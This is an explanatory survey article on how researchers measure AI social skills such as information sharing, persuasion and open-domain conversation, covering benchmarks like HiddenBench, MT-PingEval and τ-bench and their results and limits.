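# Behavioural social intelligence in AI: measuring information sharing, social influence and open-domain conversation

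## Three social skills and three ways of testing them

Behavioural social intelligence is skill at reaching social goals through communication and action, as distinct from understanding minds or situations. AI researchers use the idea to describe what a system can get done in conversation, beyond what it can work out about people. A short exchange can involve most of this skill. Suppose a customer tells the assistant on a garden centre's website that they want a hedge. The assistant asks whether the ground stays wet in winter. The customer says it does, so the assistant recommends hornbeam over yew, because yew roots rot in waterlogged soil. The customer mentions having moved in a month ago, and the assistant asks how they are finding the town.

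The question about the soil is an example of information sharing, which means giving and obtaining facts in conversation so that someone can complete a task. The state of the ground is private information because the customer knows it and the assistant does not. Asking for such a fact is called elicitation, and stating a fact one has, as the customer does in answering, is called disclosure.

The recommendation is an attempt at social influence, which means using interaction to change what another person believes, wants, feels or does. Persuasion is social influence that aims to move a person towards a stated position or act, here buying hornbeam. Comforting a customer whose last hedge died would also be social influence, because it changes how the customer feels, but it wouldn't be persuasion.

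The remark about the town is an example of open-domain conversation, whose goal is the relationship between the speakers. It has no fixed topic and no external task to judge its success by.

These skills correspond more to goals than to individual sentences, since one sentence can serve several goals. The remark about yew roots gives the customer a fact and also pushes them towards hornbeam. The friendly question about the town might reveal that they have a dog, which matters because yew is poisonous to dogs. A test of one skill can therefore unintentionally measure another, and it is an open question whether these are three abilities or one ability that researchers measure in three ways.

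### Where the idea came from

Kihlstrom and Cantor (2000), in *Social Intelligence*, credit the psychologist Edward Thorndike with coining the term "social intelligence" in 1920. Thorndike distinguished between abstract, mechanical and social intelligence, which are the abilities to handle ideas, objects and people respectively. Mathur, Liang and Morency (2024), in *Advancing Social Intelligence in AI Agents*, trace the term back to Dewey in 1909 and Lull in 1911, when social scientists wanted children to learn to make sense of social situations.

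Thorndike's definition had two halves, understanding people and acting wisely among them. Most later definitions kept only one. In 1927 Fred Moss and Thelma Hunt chose the active half and defined social intelligence as "the ability to get along with others". Their Scientific American article, *Are You Socially Intelligent?*, analysed the scores of 7,000 people on the George Washington University Social Intelligence Test. The test did not fit this definition very well, because someone could do well on every part without getting along with others. A short form had people judge what to do in social situations, remember names and faces, answer true-or-false questions about human behaviour, name the mental state behind a statement and pick the best ending for a joke. Weis and Süß (2005), in *Social Intelligence*, object that scores on the test depended more on understanding than on socially intelligent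 behaviour.

Martin Ford and Marie Tisak came closer to measuring action in 1983, when they had judges rate people in an interview on how effectively they spoke, how well they responded to the questions and how they behaved nonverbally. According to Kang, Day and Meara (2005), in *Social and Emotional Intelligence*, measures of social intelligence explained 18% of the variation in the judges' ratings and academic tests explained 13%. That gap is modest, and researchers have long disputed whether social intelligence is a separate human ability. AI researchers face the same difficulty as Moss and Hunt, because it is much easier to write a question with a right answer about a social situation than to set up the situation and see what someone does in it.

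### The taxonomy of 2024

*Social Intelligence Data Infrastructure* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) sorts the work on language and AI along similar lines, using three types of social intelligence. Cognitive intelligence is the use of verbal and nonverbal cues to understand other people's intents, beliefs and emotions, as when the garden-centre assistant notices that the customer is worried about the price. Situational intelligence is awareness of the social context, including the event, the norms, the culture and who is speaking. A shop assistant with this awareness knows not to ask a stranger about their divorce. Behavioural intelligence is skill in communicating and acting to reach social goals. The paper divides it into information sharing, social influence and maintaining relationships through open-domain conversation.

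Li and colleagues based this scheme on earlier psychology rather than on test scores, and they state that the three types overlap and influence one another. So the taxonomy summarises well what researchers have studied, but it can't be used to predict whether a system that is good at one of the behavioural skills will be good at the other two. Other researchers divide the field differently. Mathur and colleagues list six competencies (social perception, knowledge, memory, reasoning, creativity and interaction), and social interaction alone covers most of what Li and colleagues divide into three skills. *SocialArena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts staying in character as a separate ability, alongside reasoning about mental states and reasoning about behaviour.

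Li and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, an archive of computational linguistics papers, for work from January 2001 to October 2023. They filtered titles and abstracts by keyword, removed irrelevant papers by hand and ended with 480 datasets. Of these, 64.2% dealt with cognitive intelligence, 22.7% (about 109 datasets) with behavioural intelligence and 3.8% with situational intelligence, while 9.4% covered more than one type.

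The 22.7% figure depends on a coding rule. Two authors classified each dataset by its main focus, so conversations collected only to train a system to recognise intents count as cognitive, however much talk they contain. Conversely, some of the early behavioural work consisted of identifying powerful writing, which requires recognition, not action. The archive also omits research published elsewhere. The figures are now out of date, but the imbalance they record helps explain why so many claims about the social intelligence of AI rest on tests of understanding.

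### What the human raters preferred

Li and colleagues then tested three models: Anthropic's Claude 2, the November 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4, and the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. For each category they chose two existing datasets, one simpler and one more demanding, and drew 100 to 150 items from each. The cognitive and situational tasks had correct labels. The behavioural tasks required the model to write something, so human raters compared its text with the original human text from the dataset, and the researchers recorded how often they preferred the model's. A score of 50% would mean the model did as well as the average human writer.

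| Behavioural task | Claude 2 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily chat | 74.7% | 84.4% | 88.6% |
| Chat with a persona | 64.0% | 78.5% | 64.0% |
| Written arguments | 93.6% | 97.8% | 93.1% |
| Persuasive dialogue | 74.3% | 96.3% | 93.9% |
| Rewriting a text more positively | 83.5% | 96.2% | 92.0% |
| Counselling replies | 62.6% | 93.5% | 84.6% |

Raters preferred every model's text on every task. Li and colleagues add that the preference weakened in more interactive settings and under more constraints. In their examples, which come from Claude, the preference fell from 93.6% on written arguments to 74.3% on persuasive dialogue, and from 74.7% on daily chat to 64.0% when the model had to keep to a persona, a description of a speaker's traits, history or preferences. The persona result holds for all three models. The dialogue result is less consistent, since GPT-4 lost only a point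 and a half between written argument and dialogue, and Llama 2 gained slightly. It is therefore weak evidence that dialogue was a general weakness of the models of that time.

 It would take a similar drop in all three to support that.

None of the tasks in the table tests information sharing, although it is one of the three skills in the paper's taxonomy. The tasks are chit-chat, persuasion and therapy. Like persuasion, the therapy tasks (rewriting and counselling) are social influence, because they aim to change how someone feels. A shortage of datasets does not explain the gap, since the paper reports that behavioural datasets are spread fairly evenly over the subcategories.

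A larger problem is that raters' preferences are limited evidence of social skill. On the persuasion tasks, raters judged persuasiveness, naturalness, information content and similar qualities in text addressed to somebody else. They explained that the better replies were more specific and had a clear call to action. Those are reasonable criteria for good persuasive writing, but nobody in the study changed their mind or did anything as a result. In daily chat, raters liked replies that went a little beyond the question and offered a personal anecdote, which a language model would have to make up.

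The results also do not show that these models were better at acting than at understanding. Li and colleagues could compare a model with both the average and the best human on the cognitive tasks, but they defined no best human score for the behavioural tasks. GPT-4 scored 67.3 on detecting intended sarcasm, a cognitive task, against 90.9 for the best human. On the behavioural tasks, a model that beat an average crowd-written reply 96% of the time might still have done worse than a good fundraiser.

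### Three kinds of evidence

Some conversations produce a result that anyone can check. If the garden centre has a list of plants that tolerate wet ground, a tester can look up whether the assistant's choice is on it, without judging how pleasant the conversation was. Checking the result suits information sharing particularly well, because a tester can give each participant different facts and design the task so that neither can solve it alone. But this method can miss problems, because a correct answer may come from a lucky guess, or from a conversation so tiresome that a real customer would have left halfway through.

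Reaching the goal and behaving well can also pull apart. In *SocialEval* (2025), researchers wrote branching stories in English and another language

 and scored goal achievement separately from interpersonal ability. Models fell behind humans on both, and they tended to choose the more positive social behaviour even where it made them miss the goal.

Influence is tested differently, by measuring how much people change compared with a control group. Suppose that 30 of every 100 customers buy hornbeam after talking to the assistant. Some of them would have bought it anyway. To find out how many, the garden centre has to randomly assign customers to either the assistant or a plain catalogue. If 22 of every 100 catalogue customers buy hornbeam, the treatment effect (the average difference in outcome between the two groups) is 8 percentage points, not 30. The outcome can be an attitude, such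 as a customer's rating of hornbeam, or a behaviour, such as buying it, and the assistant may affect ratings without affecting purchases.

*PerSo* (Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues, 2026) uses a real outcome but no control group, so its evidence is useful but weaker than it would be with one. It adopts Li and colleagues' distinction between cognitive and behavioural intelligence and tests it on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to any comment that changes it. In the behavioural task, a model is given the original post and two replies, only one of which earned a delta, and has to rate that reply higher. Guessing would yield 50%. Over 200 threads, the best model, Qwen-3.5-397B, reached 76%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 71.5%. The best of three human participants reached 75%, but on only 20 threads, so one more correct answer would have put that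 person ahead of every model.

The delta is a better criterion than a rater's taste because it comes from the person whose view was at stake. Yet the researchers chose every thread so that it held one success and one failure, so the data can't be used to estimate how often a good reply changes a view that would otherwise have stayed the same. The models also only chose between replies written by people. The winning replies were on average 56% longer, although the ranking of the models stayed much the same when Zamani and colleagues removed the threads with the most lopsided lengths. Recognising the argument that worked is some evidence of social skill, but a model that can do this may not be able to write a persuasive argument itself.

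Open-domain conversation usually has neither an answer to look up nor an intended change to measure, so researchers rely on judgements of quality. Someone reads or takes part in the conversation and rates it, or picks the better of two replies. *SocialArena* is a large recent example. Wang and colleagues had 15 models, including GPT-5.1, Qwen3-Max and Claude Sonnet 4.5, reply in character to invented social scenes, and collected 17,676 human votes on pairs of replies. GPT-5.1 ranked first. The annotators also wrote critiques, and six of the ten most common themes concerned behaviour, which they mostly criticised. *SocialArena* concludes that models act less well than they understand.

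That does not necessarily contradict the 2024 results, because Li and colleagues compared model text with human text, whereas *SocialArena* compared models with each other and its ranking includes no human score. Frequent complaints about behaviour may also reflect what annotators care about most, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The models in *PerSo* and *SocialArena* are much newer than those of 2024, but neither study includes the flagship models of autumn 2026.

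Judgements of quality are easy to collect, especially when language models replace the people, so researchers apply them to all three skills, even those for which stronger evidence exists. A simulated user is a language model that plays the human side of a test conversation, and a model judge is one that scores or compares conversations in place of a human rater. In *SocialArena*, four model judges matched expert labels only 43–45% of the time, against 84% for people. Li and colleagues doubted in 2024 that simulated interactions could yield data of practical validity, because earlier studies had found caricatures and stereotypes in them. How much this matters depends on the claim. A simulated customer who states the soil type when asked may be good enough for testing whether the assistant asks. But if a simulated customer agrees to buy the hornbeam, this shows only that one language model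 can produce text to which another responds with agreement.

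## Sharing private information to solve a joint task

To share information well, a speaker must decide at every turn what to tell, what to ask, and whether the two sides now know enough to act. In the garden-centre example, the customer may not realise that wet ground matters to a hedge, and so could easily leave it out. Either the customer can mention the puddles or the assistant can ask about them, but both can easily miss the problem because neither can see what the other has left out.

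In 1975 the philosopher Paul Grice described cooperative speech in four maxims, which *Flout at Your Own Risk* (VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2026) applies to AI agents. Quality means saying only what is true, quantity means giving as much information as the listener needs and no more, relation means keeping to what is relevant, and manner means being clear. A customer answering the question about wet ground could break the maxim of quantity by saying too little ("it's an ordinary garden") or too much (forty years of the garden's history). The maxims are most useful for deciding what to tell, less useful for deciding what to ask, and give very little guidance on when to stop.

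### What a fair test needs

When two agents fail at a joint task, they may have communicated badly, or the task may have been too hard for them. A tester can separate these explanations by giving one agent all the facts. If that agent succeeds, the pair probably failed because they communicated badly. If either agent could have solved the task with only its own facts, the pair's success doesn't show skill at sharing. A fair test is therefore one that an agent can solve with all the facts but not with only its own. In the tests below, both agents also want the same result, which rules out questions meant to persuade.

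Another problem for the tester is that agents might copy out all their information. Working systems often cannot do this. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) lists limits on bandwidth, memory and context length (how much text a model can take in at once), and notes that one agent may be unable to interpret another's observations. To prevent copying, test designers either impose a similar limit or keep the agents from knowing that their facts differ.

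### A fixed budget over more turns

*MT-PINGEVAL* (Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues, 2026) took the first approach. It has five games in which two language models hold different information and have to reach an answer together. In one, each player sees a position from the same chess game, and they work out which position came first. In another, each player sees one photograph, and they answer a question about both. In two more, one player describes a picture so that the other can pick it out from several. In the last, the players look for an acquaintance they share. A program checks the answers. Both players are models acting for themselves, so the test does not need a simulated user.

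Eisenstein and colleagues wanted games that reward real exchange, which they defined using levels of interactivity. Player 1 holds private information X₁, player 2 holds X₂, and player 1 gives the answer. Each player has an encoding function, a rule for turning their own information and the conversation so far into a message of at most n tokens (the words and word fragments that models read and write). For a given n and target score c, a game is level-k interactive if some encoding functions let player 1 expect a score above c after k messages.

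At level 0, player 1 needs no help. At level 1, one message from player 2 is enough, even though player 2 knows nothing about X₁. An example is naming the main object in a picture. At level 2, player 1 has to speak first. If the question is whose picture contains more beads, player 1 asks how many are in player 2's picture, and player 2 replies "three". At level 3, player 2 might list in broad terms what is in X₂, player 1 picks out the items that are also in X₁, and player 2 describes those in detail.

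Every level-k interactive game is also level-(k+1) interactive, since the players can waste a message. The useful games for a test are therefore level-k but not level-(k−1) interactive, for some k of 2 or more. Nobody can calculate a game's level in advance, because it also depends on the players. A model that summarises better, or infers more from a summary, needs fewer messages.

The experiment gives each player 128 tokens and varies the number of turns. In the two-turn version, one player sends a single message of up to 128 tokens and the other answers. In the 16-turn version, each player has eight messages of 16 tokens. There are also versions with four and eight turns. More turns should never hurt, because a player can always convey the same information by splitting the long message into eight pieces and sending them in order while the partner waits. In a game that rewards exchange,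 more turns should help, because each player can adjust to what the other has said.

In the name game, for example, each player has a table of 9, 16 or 25 people with five details about each, such as employer, star sign and favourite musician. The players have to find the one person who appears in both tables. In one game between two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Alice asked whether Bob knew a Michael at Cisco. Bob did not, and asked about Apple. After several more turns like this, Alice happened to mention an Isabella who worked at Tesla and liked Miles Davis. Bob immediately and correctly selected the Isabella in his own table, without checking the last detail, a food allergy.

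Alice and Bob could have finished much sooner. Alice's table of nine people contained only seven different first names, and Isabella was the only one of them in Bob's table. A seven-word message listing those names would have let Bob answer immediately, so this game was only level-1 interactive for a player who thought of sending it. Listing names would not settle every game, because another table in the benchmark includes two people called Asher who differ only in where they work. Even there, it would leave far fewer people to discuss.

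### Why the extra turns didn't help

Eisenstein and colleagues ran 1,000 examples of each game with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and two smaller open models. With few exceptions, scores stayed flat or fell as the number of turns increased. On questions about pairs of photographs, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 61.5% at two turns to 58.8% at 16 when it could reason privately before each message (a setting called thinking). Without thinking, its score rose from 53.2% to 59.3%, which suggests that conversation and private reasoning can partly substitute for each other.

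Every model got worse in the two picture-selection games, mainly because it stopped too early. This is a failure of the third decision, judging when one knows enough. In the photograph version, Gemini 2.5 Pro used on average fewer than four of its 16 available turns, although the guesser was instructed that asking was better than guessing wrongly.

Scores rose substantially with more turns only in the name game, and mostly because of luck. The models usually tried one person per turn, so more turns meant more guesses. Eisenstein and colleagues compared them with a simple program that proposed a random person from the table each turn, without repeating any. At 16 turns, the random program beat every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with thinking. Trying one person per turn also caused the models' low scores at two and four turns, because it left most of the space in a long message unused.

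A flat score is weaker evidence than a falling one. Since nobody can calculate a game's level, a flat score might mean that one good message was already enough for that model. That wouldn't explain a falling score, because the players could have avoided the drop by keeping to the two-turn strategy.

Neither excessive agreement nor empty phrasing fully explains the models' difficulties. In eight-turn chess games, when a thinking Gemini model accepted its partner's suggested answer, that answer was correct 90% of the time for Flash and 95% for Pro, above their overall success rates of 83.4% and 91.4%. The models' messages also contained plenty of content, though it was badly chosen. On a measure of how much content the words carry, the models scored between 40 and 70 in the photograph game, while people, who often say "okay" and "um", scored about 25.

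The human figures come from an earlier study in which pairs of people played a similar photograph game by voice. They succeeded 86–91% of the time, more often than any of the models, and each pair used about 60 words per game. The people had more images to choose from than the models did (12 distractors, compared with six pictures for the models), but they had no limit on words or turns and never had to consider that no picture matched. They also had five minutes to finish as many games as they could, which encouraged brevity.

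Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that people were more efficient and more accurate than the models, but the evidence for efficiency is weaker. They estimate that a word corresponds to about 1.3 model tokens, so the 60 words people used come to about 80 tokens, while each model player used fewer than 50 in nearly every setting. They did not run a human test of the name game, though they mention that people they tried it on struggled to find a good strategy.

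Eisenstein and colleagues repeated the test with a newer model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose model card, *Right Answers, Wrong States* (2026), dates to May 2026, and found similar trends. They also let the total word budget grow with the number of turns. The model then improved at chess, but it did not improve consistently on any of the games with pictures.

### Facts that only one member of a group has

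MT-PingEval takes the two-turn game as its baseline, so it measures what players gain from exchange. It does not compare the pair with a single player who sees everything. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports that comparison as its main result, using HiddenBench, a benchmark based on a method from social psychology called the hidden profile. In a hidden-profile task, every member of a group gets the same facts, which point to a wrong answer, and a fact that no one else has. Together, the private facts reveal the right answer, but nobody knows which of their facts are private.

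In one task, four village leaders have to evacuate before a storm resumes. They can cross a bridge to West City, take a tunnel to East Town, or go up to North Hill. All four know that West City has hotels with supplies and that East Town offers shelter and volunteers. North Hill looks like the worst choice because they also know that it has only a school without much privacy and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails there.

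One leader also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a large fire has blocked the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, leaving the driveway to North Hill, but each fact is of little use alone. The leader who knows about the river has no particular reason to mention it, since the bridge is still above water, and the leader who knows about the dam may not realise how high the river is. This makes the task a good test of elicitation, because the facts that matter do not look important to the leaders who hold them.

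Li, Naito and Shirado ran 65 such tasks with 15 models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families, usually in groups of four copies of one model. In groups where the facts were split among members, an average of 30.1% of agents chose correctly after discussion, compared with 80.7% of single agents given all the facts. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1% after discussion and 98.1% with all the facts. GPT-5-Nano did not improve with discussion. Strong individual reasoning did not reliably predict strong group performance.

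People find these tasks hard as well. Li, Naito and Shirado recruited 96 people, in groups of four, for three of the tasks. The share who chose correctly rose from 12.5% before discussion to 38.5% after a 15-minute chat, compared with 60.4% among people who had all the facts from the start. On the same three tasks, GPT-4.1 rose from 0.8% before discussion to 23.3% after it, and scored 73.3% when given all the facts. Discussion therefore closed a little over half of the gap between the pre-discussion and all-facts scores for people, and just under a third of it for GPT-4.1. This comparison covers only one model and three tasks, so it doesn't show that people are better at hidden profiles in general. Some of the later Gemini results are much higher than 38.5%, though on a different set of tasks.

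To find where the models went wrong, the researchers forced every agent to state all its facts in the first round. On 18 tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's score from 3.7% to 92.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%. The agents could combine the facts once they had them, so their main failure was in sharing them. Telling the agents to share helped less. On the three tasks that people had also tried, an instruction to share everything raised GPT-4.1's score from 23.3% to 46.7%, and a warning that others might hold different facts raised it to 36.7%.

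The standard instructions may have made this worse by limiting each reply to one or two sentences, which leaves an agent little room to pass on eight facts. But brevity can't be the whole explanation, because a two-stage procedure that also required only short contributions worked well. In the first stage, which lasts two rounds, each agent shares one or two facts that bear on the decision and gives one reason why the current favourite may be wrong. In the second, each agent sums up the strongest evidence and the remaining doubts, then votes. With this procedure, GPT-4.1 rose from 3.7% to 80.0%, Gemini 2.5 Flash from 17.3% to 72.7%, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite from 4.3% to 74.3%.

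Those starting points are suspiciously low. With ordinary discussion, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.0% and Flash-Lite 39.4% on the whole benchmark, but they scored only 17.3% and 4.3% on these 18 tasks, 15 of which were drawn at random. Measured against the whole-benchmark scores, the procedure would add about 18 points for Flash and 35 for Flash-Lite. Those gains are still large for such a simple change, but much smaller than the headline figures.

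Disagreement had less predictable effects. Telling one of four GPT-4.1 agents to argue against the others raised accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2%. The same change cut accuracy for Gemini 2.5 Flash agents from 88.9% to 30.6%. An objector seems to help a group that agrees too soon but disrupt one that already shares information well.

### Does it matter that GPT-4.1 chose the tasks?

GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the 65 tasks. From 200 candidates, Li, Naito and Shirado kept those on which GPT-4.1 agents, before any discussion, chose correctly at least 80% of the time when given all the facts and at most 20% of the time when the facts were split among them. A fair test should be solvable with all the facts and hard to solve without sharing them. The two thresholds check for this, but using one model to apply them could bias the result.

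The first threshold probably raises the 80.7% figure, because it removes tasks that GPT-4.1 did poorly on even when given all the facts. The effect should be strongest for GPT-4.1 and models that reason similarly. Across the 15 models, scores with all the facts ranged from 43.5% to 98.1%. GPT-4.1 may also have written a task with a wrong answer and then given the same wrong answer when solving it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 98.1% suggests that this happened rarely, if at all.

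The low scores before discussion are less of a worry. The filter guaranteed them only for GPT-4.1, but every other model also scored below 22%. More importantly, neither threshold considered scores after discussion, so the filter did not select for tasks on which discussion fails. The three hand-written tasks that people also tried did not go through the filter, and GPT-4.1 still fell 50 points short on them of its score with all the facts. The filter may therefore have changed the size of the gap, but it probably did not create it.

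The instructions for writing the tasks limit what we can conclude from the result more than the filter does. They required the shared facts to favour a wrong option, even when an agent added its own private fact. In ordinary work, shared facts often favour the right option. The 30.1% measures how models cope with a deliberately misleading situation, so we can't use it to estimate how often groups of AI agents make bad decisions.

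### Newer models, with and without a controller

In *Consilience*, Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) ran HiddenBench on newer models, including the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When the agents spoke in a fixed order, the DeepSeek groups chose correctly on 43.1% of tasks. Agents with all the facts and no discussion chose correctly on 95.4%. This 52-point gap is close to the average for the 15 older models, which is further evidence that better individual reasoning has not fixed the problem. The result is also a check on the filter, since DeepSeek comes from a different developer and does very well on the tasks when it has all the facts.

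Babu and colleagues then added a controller, a separate program that manages the conversation. After each message, it estimates how undecided the group is, how much the agents disagree, and whether the message added anything new. It then picks one of four steps: challenge the leading answer, clarify a disagreement, ask for new evidence, or bring in an agent who has said little. With a controller that followed fixed rules, DeepSeek-V4-Pro got every task right. Across 12 models, accuracy averaged 83% with the same controller, against 26% for discussion in a fixed order. Accuracy dropped most when the researchers removed the option to bring in a quiet agent.

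The controller contributes no facts and does not answer the question, but it decides what kind of information to ask for, whom to ask and, in some versions, when to stop. The test was designed mostly to measure those decisions. The result shows that DeepSeek agents reach the right answer when a controller runs their discussion well, which is useful for anyone building such a system, but it doesn't show that the agents have learned to run the discussion themselves. Neither *Consilience* nor the earlier studies include the flagship models of autumn 2026.

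### Asking, telling and doing without either

Groups in hidden-profile tasks can fail because nobody asks for information or because nobody shares it, and the overall score does not distinguish between these causes. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2025) separated them in *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* by controlling which kinds of message the agents could send.

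They turned the Einstein puzzle, a classic logic puzzle, into a two-player game. The players sit on opposite sides of a table and have to put objects into bins at its four corners. Each player can reach only two of the bins and knows only some of the rules, for example that two objects belong in the same bin or in diagonally opposite ones. It takes both players' rules to determine the single correct arrangement. On each turn, a player can move an object or, in versions that allow it, send a message.

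Peng and colleagues trained four versions of three small open models on solutions from a planning program. One version could both ask and tell, one could only tell, one could only ask (though it could still answer its partner's questions), and one could do neither. The table gives the percentage of 300 new games that pairs of two of these models solved, with and without written reasoning before each move.

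| What both agents could do | Llama 3, no reasoning | Llama 3.1, no reasoning | Llama 3, with reasoning | Llama 3.1, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask and tell | 13.7% | 27.3% | 29.7% | 58.7% |
| Ask only | 17.7% | 33.7% | 52.3% | 56.7% |
| Tell only | 9.3% | 26.0% | 26.0% | 37.0% |
| Neither | 81.3% | 84.7% | 33.3% | 38.3% |

Agents that could only ask did better than agents that could only tell in every column, and also for the third model, Qwen2.5. The agents that could only ask still answered questions, so the comparison is between giving facts on request and volunteering them. Volunteering is harder because the speaker has to guess what the partner already knows. When Llama 3.1 agents could only tell, 79% of the messages that shared a rule were redundant, compared with fewer than 1% when they could only share on request.

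Having both options was not clearly better than asking alone. For Llama 3.1 with reasoning, the two-point difference was within the margin of error, and for Llama 3 with reasoning, asking alone was far better. The full range of messages gave Llama 3.1 a clear lead over asking alone, at 89.3% against 82.7%, only when the researchers added a program that filtered out moves that broke the rules or repeated known facts.

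The agents also needed compatible abilities. Even with the checking program, pairs solved 41% of games when one agent could only tell and the other could only ask. The asking agent could obtain facts but could not volunteer its own, and its partner never asked for them.

The strangest result is in the bottom row of the table, where two Llama models that could not communicate and did not reason in writing solved over 81% of games, far more than when they could talk. They did it by trial and error. The game rejects some wrong placements, so an agent that keeps trying bins will often find the right one. The Llama models had also memorised patterns of moves that tended to work. The game therefore fails half of the fairness test, because agents can solve it without talking. Someone who saw only the success rates would conclude that these models were the best collaborators in the study.

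In a study where 30 people played with the agents, teams with an agent that could ask and tell won 92.2% of games, and teams with a silent agent won 91.1%, in almost the same number of steps. But the silent agent made nearly twice as many rejected placements (3.64 per game against 1.92), and participants found its behaviour more confusing. They also kept sending it messages, about three per game, although it never replied.

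One response is to reward good questions and answers directly during training, whatever the final result. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026), an agent earns no credit for asking for the same fact again, and it loses points for each turn it fails to answer a request that it could answer.

### Which of Grice's maxims matter most

In July 2026, VanderHoeven and colleagues used Grice's maxims to study which kinds of bad message do the most harm. Three agents, called directors, each see one side of a structure made of toy bricks. They instruct a fourth agent, the builder, which is the only one that can move the bricks and has 20 turns to build the structure.

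The paper defines an instruction as fully actionable when it meets two conditions. First, everything it states must be true of the director's own view, and at least some of it must not yet be true of the bricks on the board. Second, the number of facts that the director both states and sees must equal the number that the director either states or still needs to convey. VanderHoeven and colleagues prove that an instruction is fully actionable exactly when it obeys all four maxims.

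The proof depends heavily on these definitions. Suppose a director can see four missing bricks, treats each as one fact, and describes one perfectly. The ratio is then one quarter, so the instruction falls short, even though the builder can place only one brick per turn and has been told exactly where it goes. The proof does make a testable prediction. If an instruction is false or irrelevant, the move should fail outright, because the builder has no correct move to find. If it is too long, incomplete or unclear, a capable builder may still work out what the director meant.

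In the team's first check, a single builder that saw all three sides finished with about 93% of the structure in place, a gain of 62 to 64 percentage points from the start. When directors had to give the instructions, the gain fell to 10 points for GPT-4.1-mini and 16 for GPT-5.4-mini, although every agent could still see all three sides. When the agents could not see each other's sides, the gain fell further, to between 6 and 9 points in the versions where the builder could test moves before making them. GPT-5.6-Luna, a newer model that the team tried only with all sides visible, gained 63 points alone and 13 with directors.

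Most of the loss, then, came from having to give and follow instructions, before anyone had private information. The comparison is imperfect because the single builder also received three suggested legal moves at each step. Even so, in the other tests, a group that does worse than one fully informed agent may be bad at passing on instructions as well as at finding out what its members know.

The individual maxims mostly had the predicted effects. Builders failed more often when a director described the bricks inaccurately or kept giving instructions about a side that was already finished. Long messages from one untrained director model caused more failures for GPT-4.1-mini but had little effect on GPT-5.4-mini. Giving two instructions at once, which the team used to test unclear manner, made almost no difference. VanderHoeven and colleagues therefore rank quality as the most important maxim,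 followed by relation, quantity and manner.

That ranking is tentative. Message length is a crude measure of quantity, since a short message can leave out something essential, and two clear instructions in one turn are not especially obscure. A model judged accuracy by the colour, size and layer of the bricks, and its judgements were only weakly related to how well the builder's moves fitted the plan. The rank correlation was about 0.06 or 0.07 depending on the builder, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

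## Finding out what a user needs

In the games between equals, each side holds part of the answer. A customer and an assistant have more distinct roles. The customer knows what they want, and the assistant has the stock list, the order system and the shop's rules. If the garden-centre customer wants to change last week's order, the assistant has to find out which order they mean, what they want instead and how they will pay the difference, and then make the change correctly.

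### From filled slots to a changed database

Researchers call this task-oriented dialogue, and for years they measured it mainly by slot filling. A slot is a piece of information the system needs before it can act, such as the day or the number of guests for a restaurant booking. The tester compares the system's entries with the correct ones. MultiWOZ, a well-known collection of conversations from 2018, covers several kinds of booking, with a person playing the system's part. A program tested on it reads "a table for four on Friday" and records four as the number of guests and Friday as the day.

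This tests whether a system understands the customer's answers, but not whether it would have asked the right questions, because a person has already asked them. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) replaces the pre-written conversation with a live one. The benchmark was developed at Sierra, which builds customer-service agents, and has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. A language model plays a customer with a written goal that the agent can't see. The agent can look up and change records in a database, and has to follow a written policy.

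In one retail task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop can do either the return or the exchange, but not both. The customer would choose whichever saves more money, but wants to know both amounts. The agent therefore has to explain this restriction and find out which option the customer prefers. At the end, a program checks that the agent returned the bottle, changed nothing else in the database and mentioned both amounts, $54.04 and $41.64.

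Checking only the final state lets the conversation take any course, but it misses some bad behaviour. An agent that returns the bottle without asking the customer to confirm breaks the policy but still passes. In other tasks the right outcome is no change, as when a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. GPT-4o, the best model in the 2024 experiments, scored lower than the do-nothing agent on the airline tasks, at 35.2%.

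### Succeeding every time

The success rate is the average share of trials in which an agent completes its task. A shop also needs to know whether the agent will succeed again when the next customer wants the same thing. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all k independent trials of a task, averaged over tasks. If an agent succeeds in c of n trials, the estimate for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from c.

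Suppose two agents each try two tasks four times.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Success rate | pass^2 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 75% | 58% | 50% |
| Agent B | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 50% | 0% |

Both agents have the same success rate, but a shop could rely on Agent A for the first task and on Agent B for neither. In 2024, GPT-4o had a success rate of 61.2% on the retail tasks and a pass^8 of just under 25%. If every task had been equally hard for it, its pass^8 would have been about 2% (0.612 to the eighth power). GPT-4o was therefore more like Agent A, reliable on some tasks and erratic on others.

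### Do these tests still separate the best models?

The older tasks no longer separate the leading models very well. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* reports that these models routinely score above 80% on the retail, airline and telecom tasks. The telecom tasks come from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. *MUA-RL* (2025) explains that the customer in τ²-bench can also use tools, as in a technical support call. The top three scores on Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* are 99.1%, 99.1% and 98.8%.

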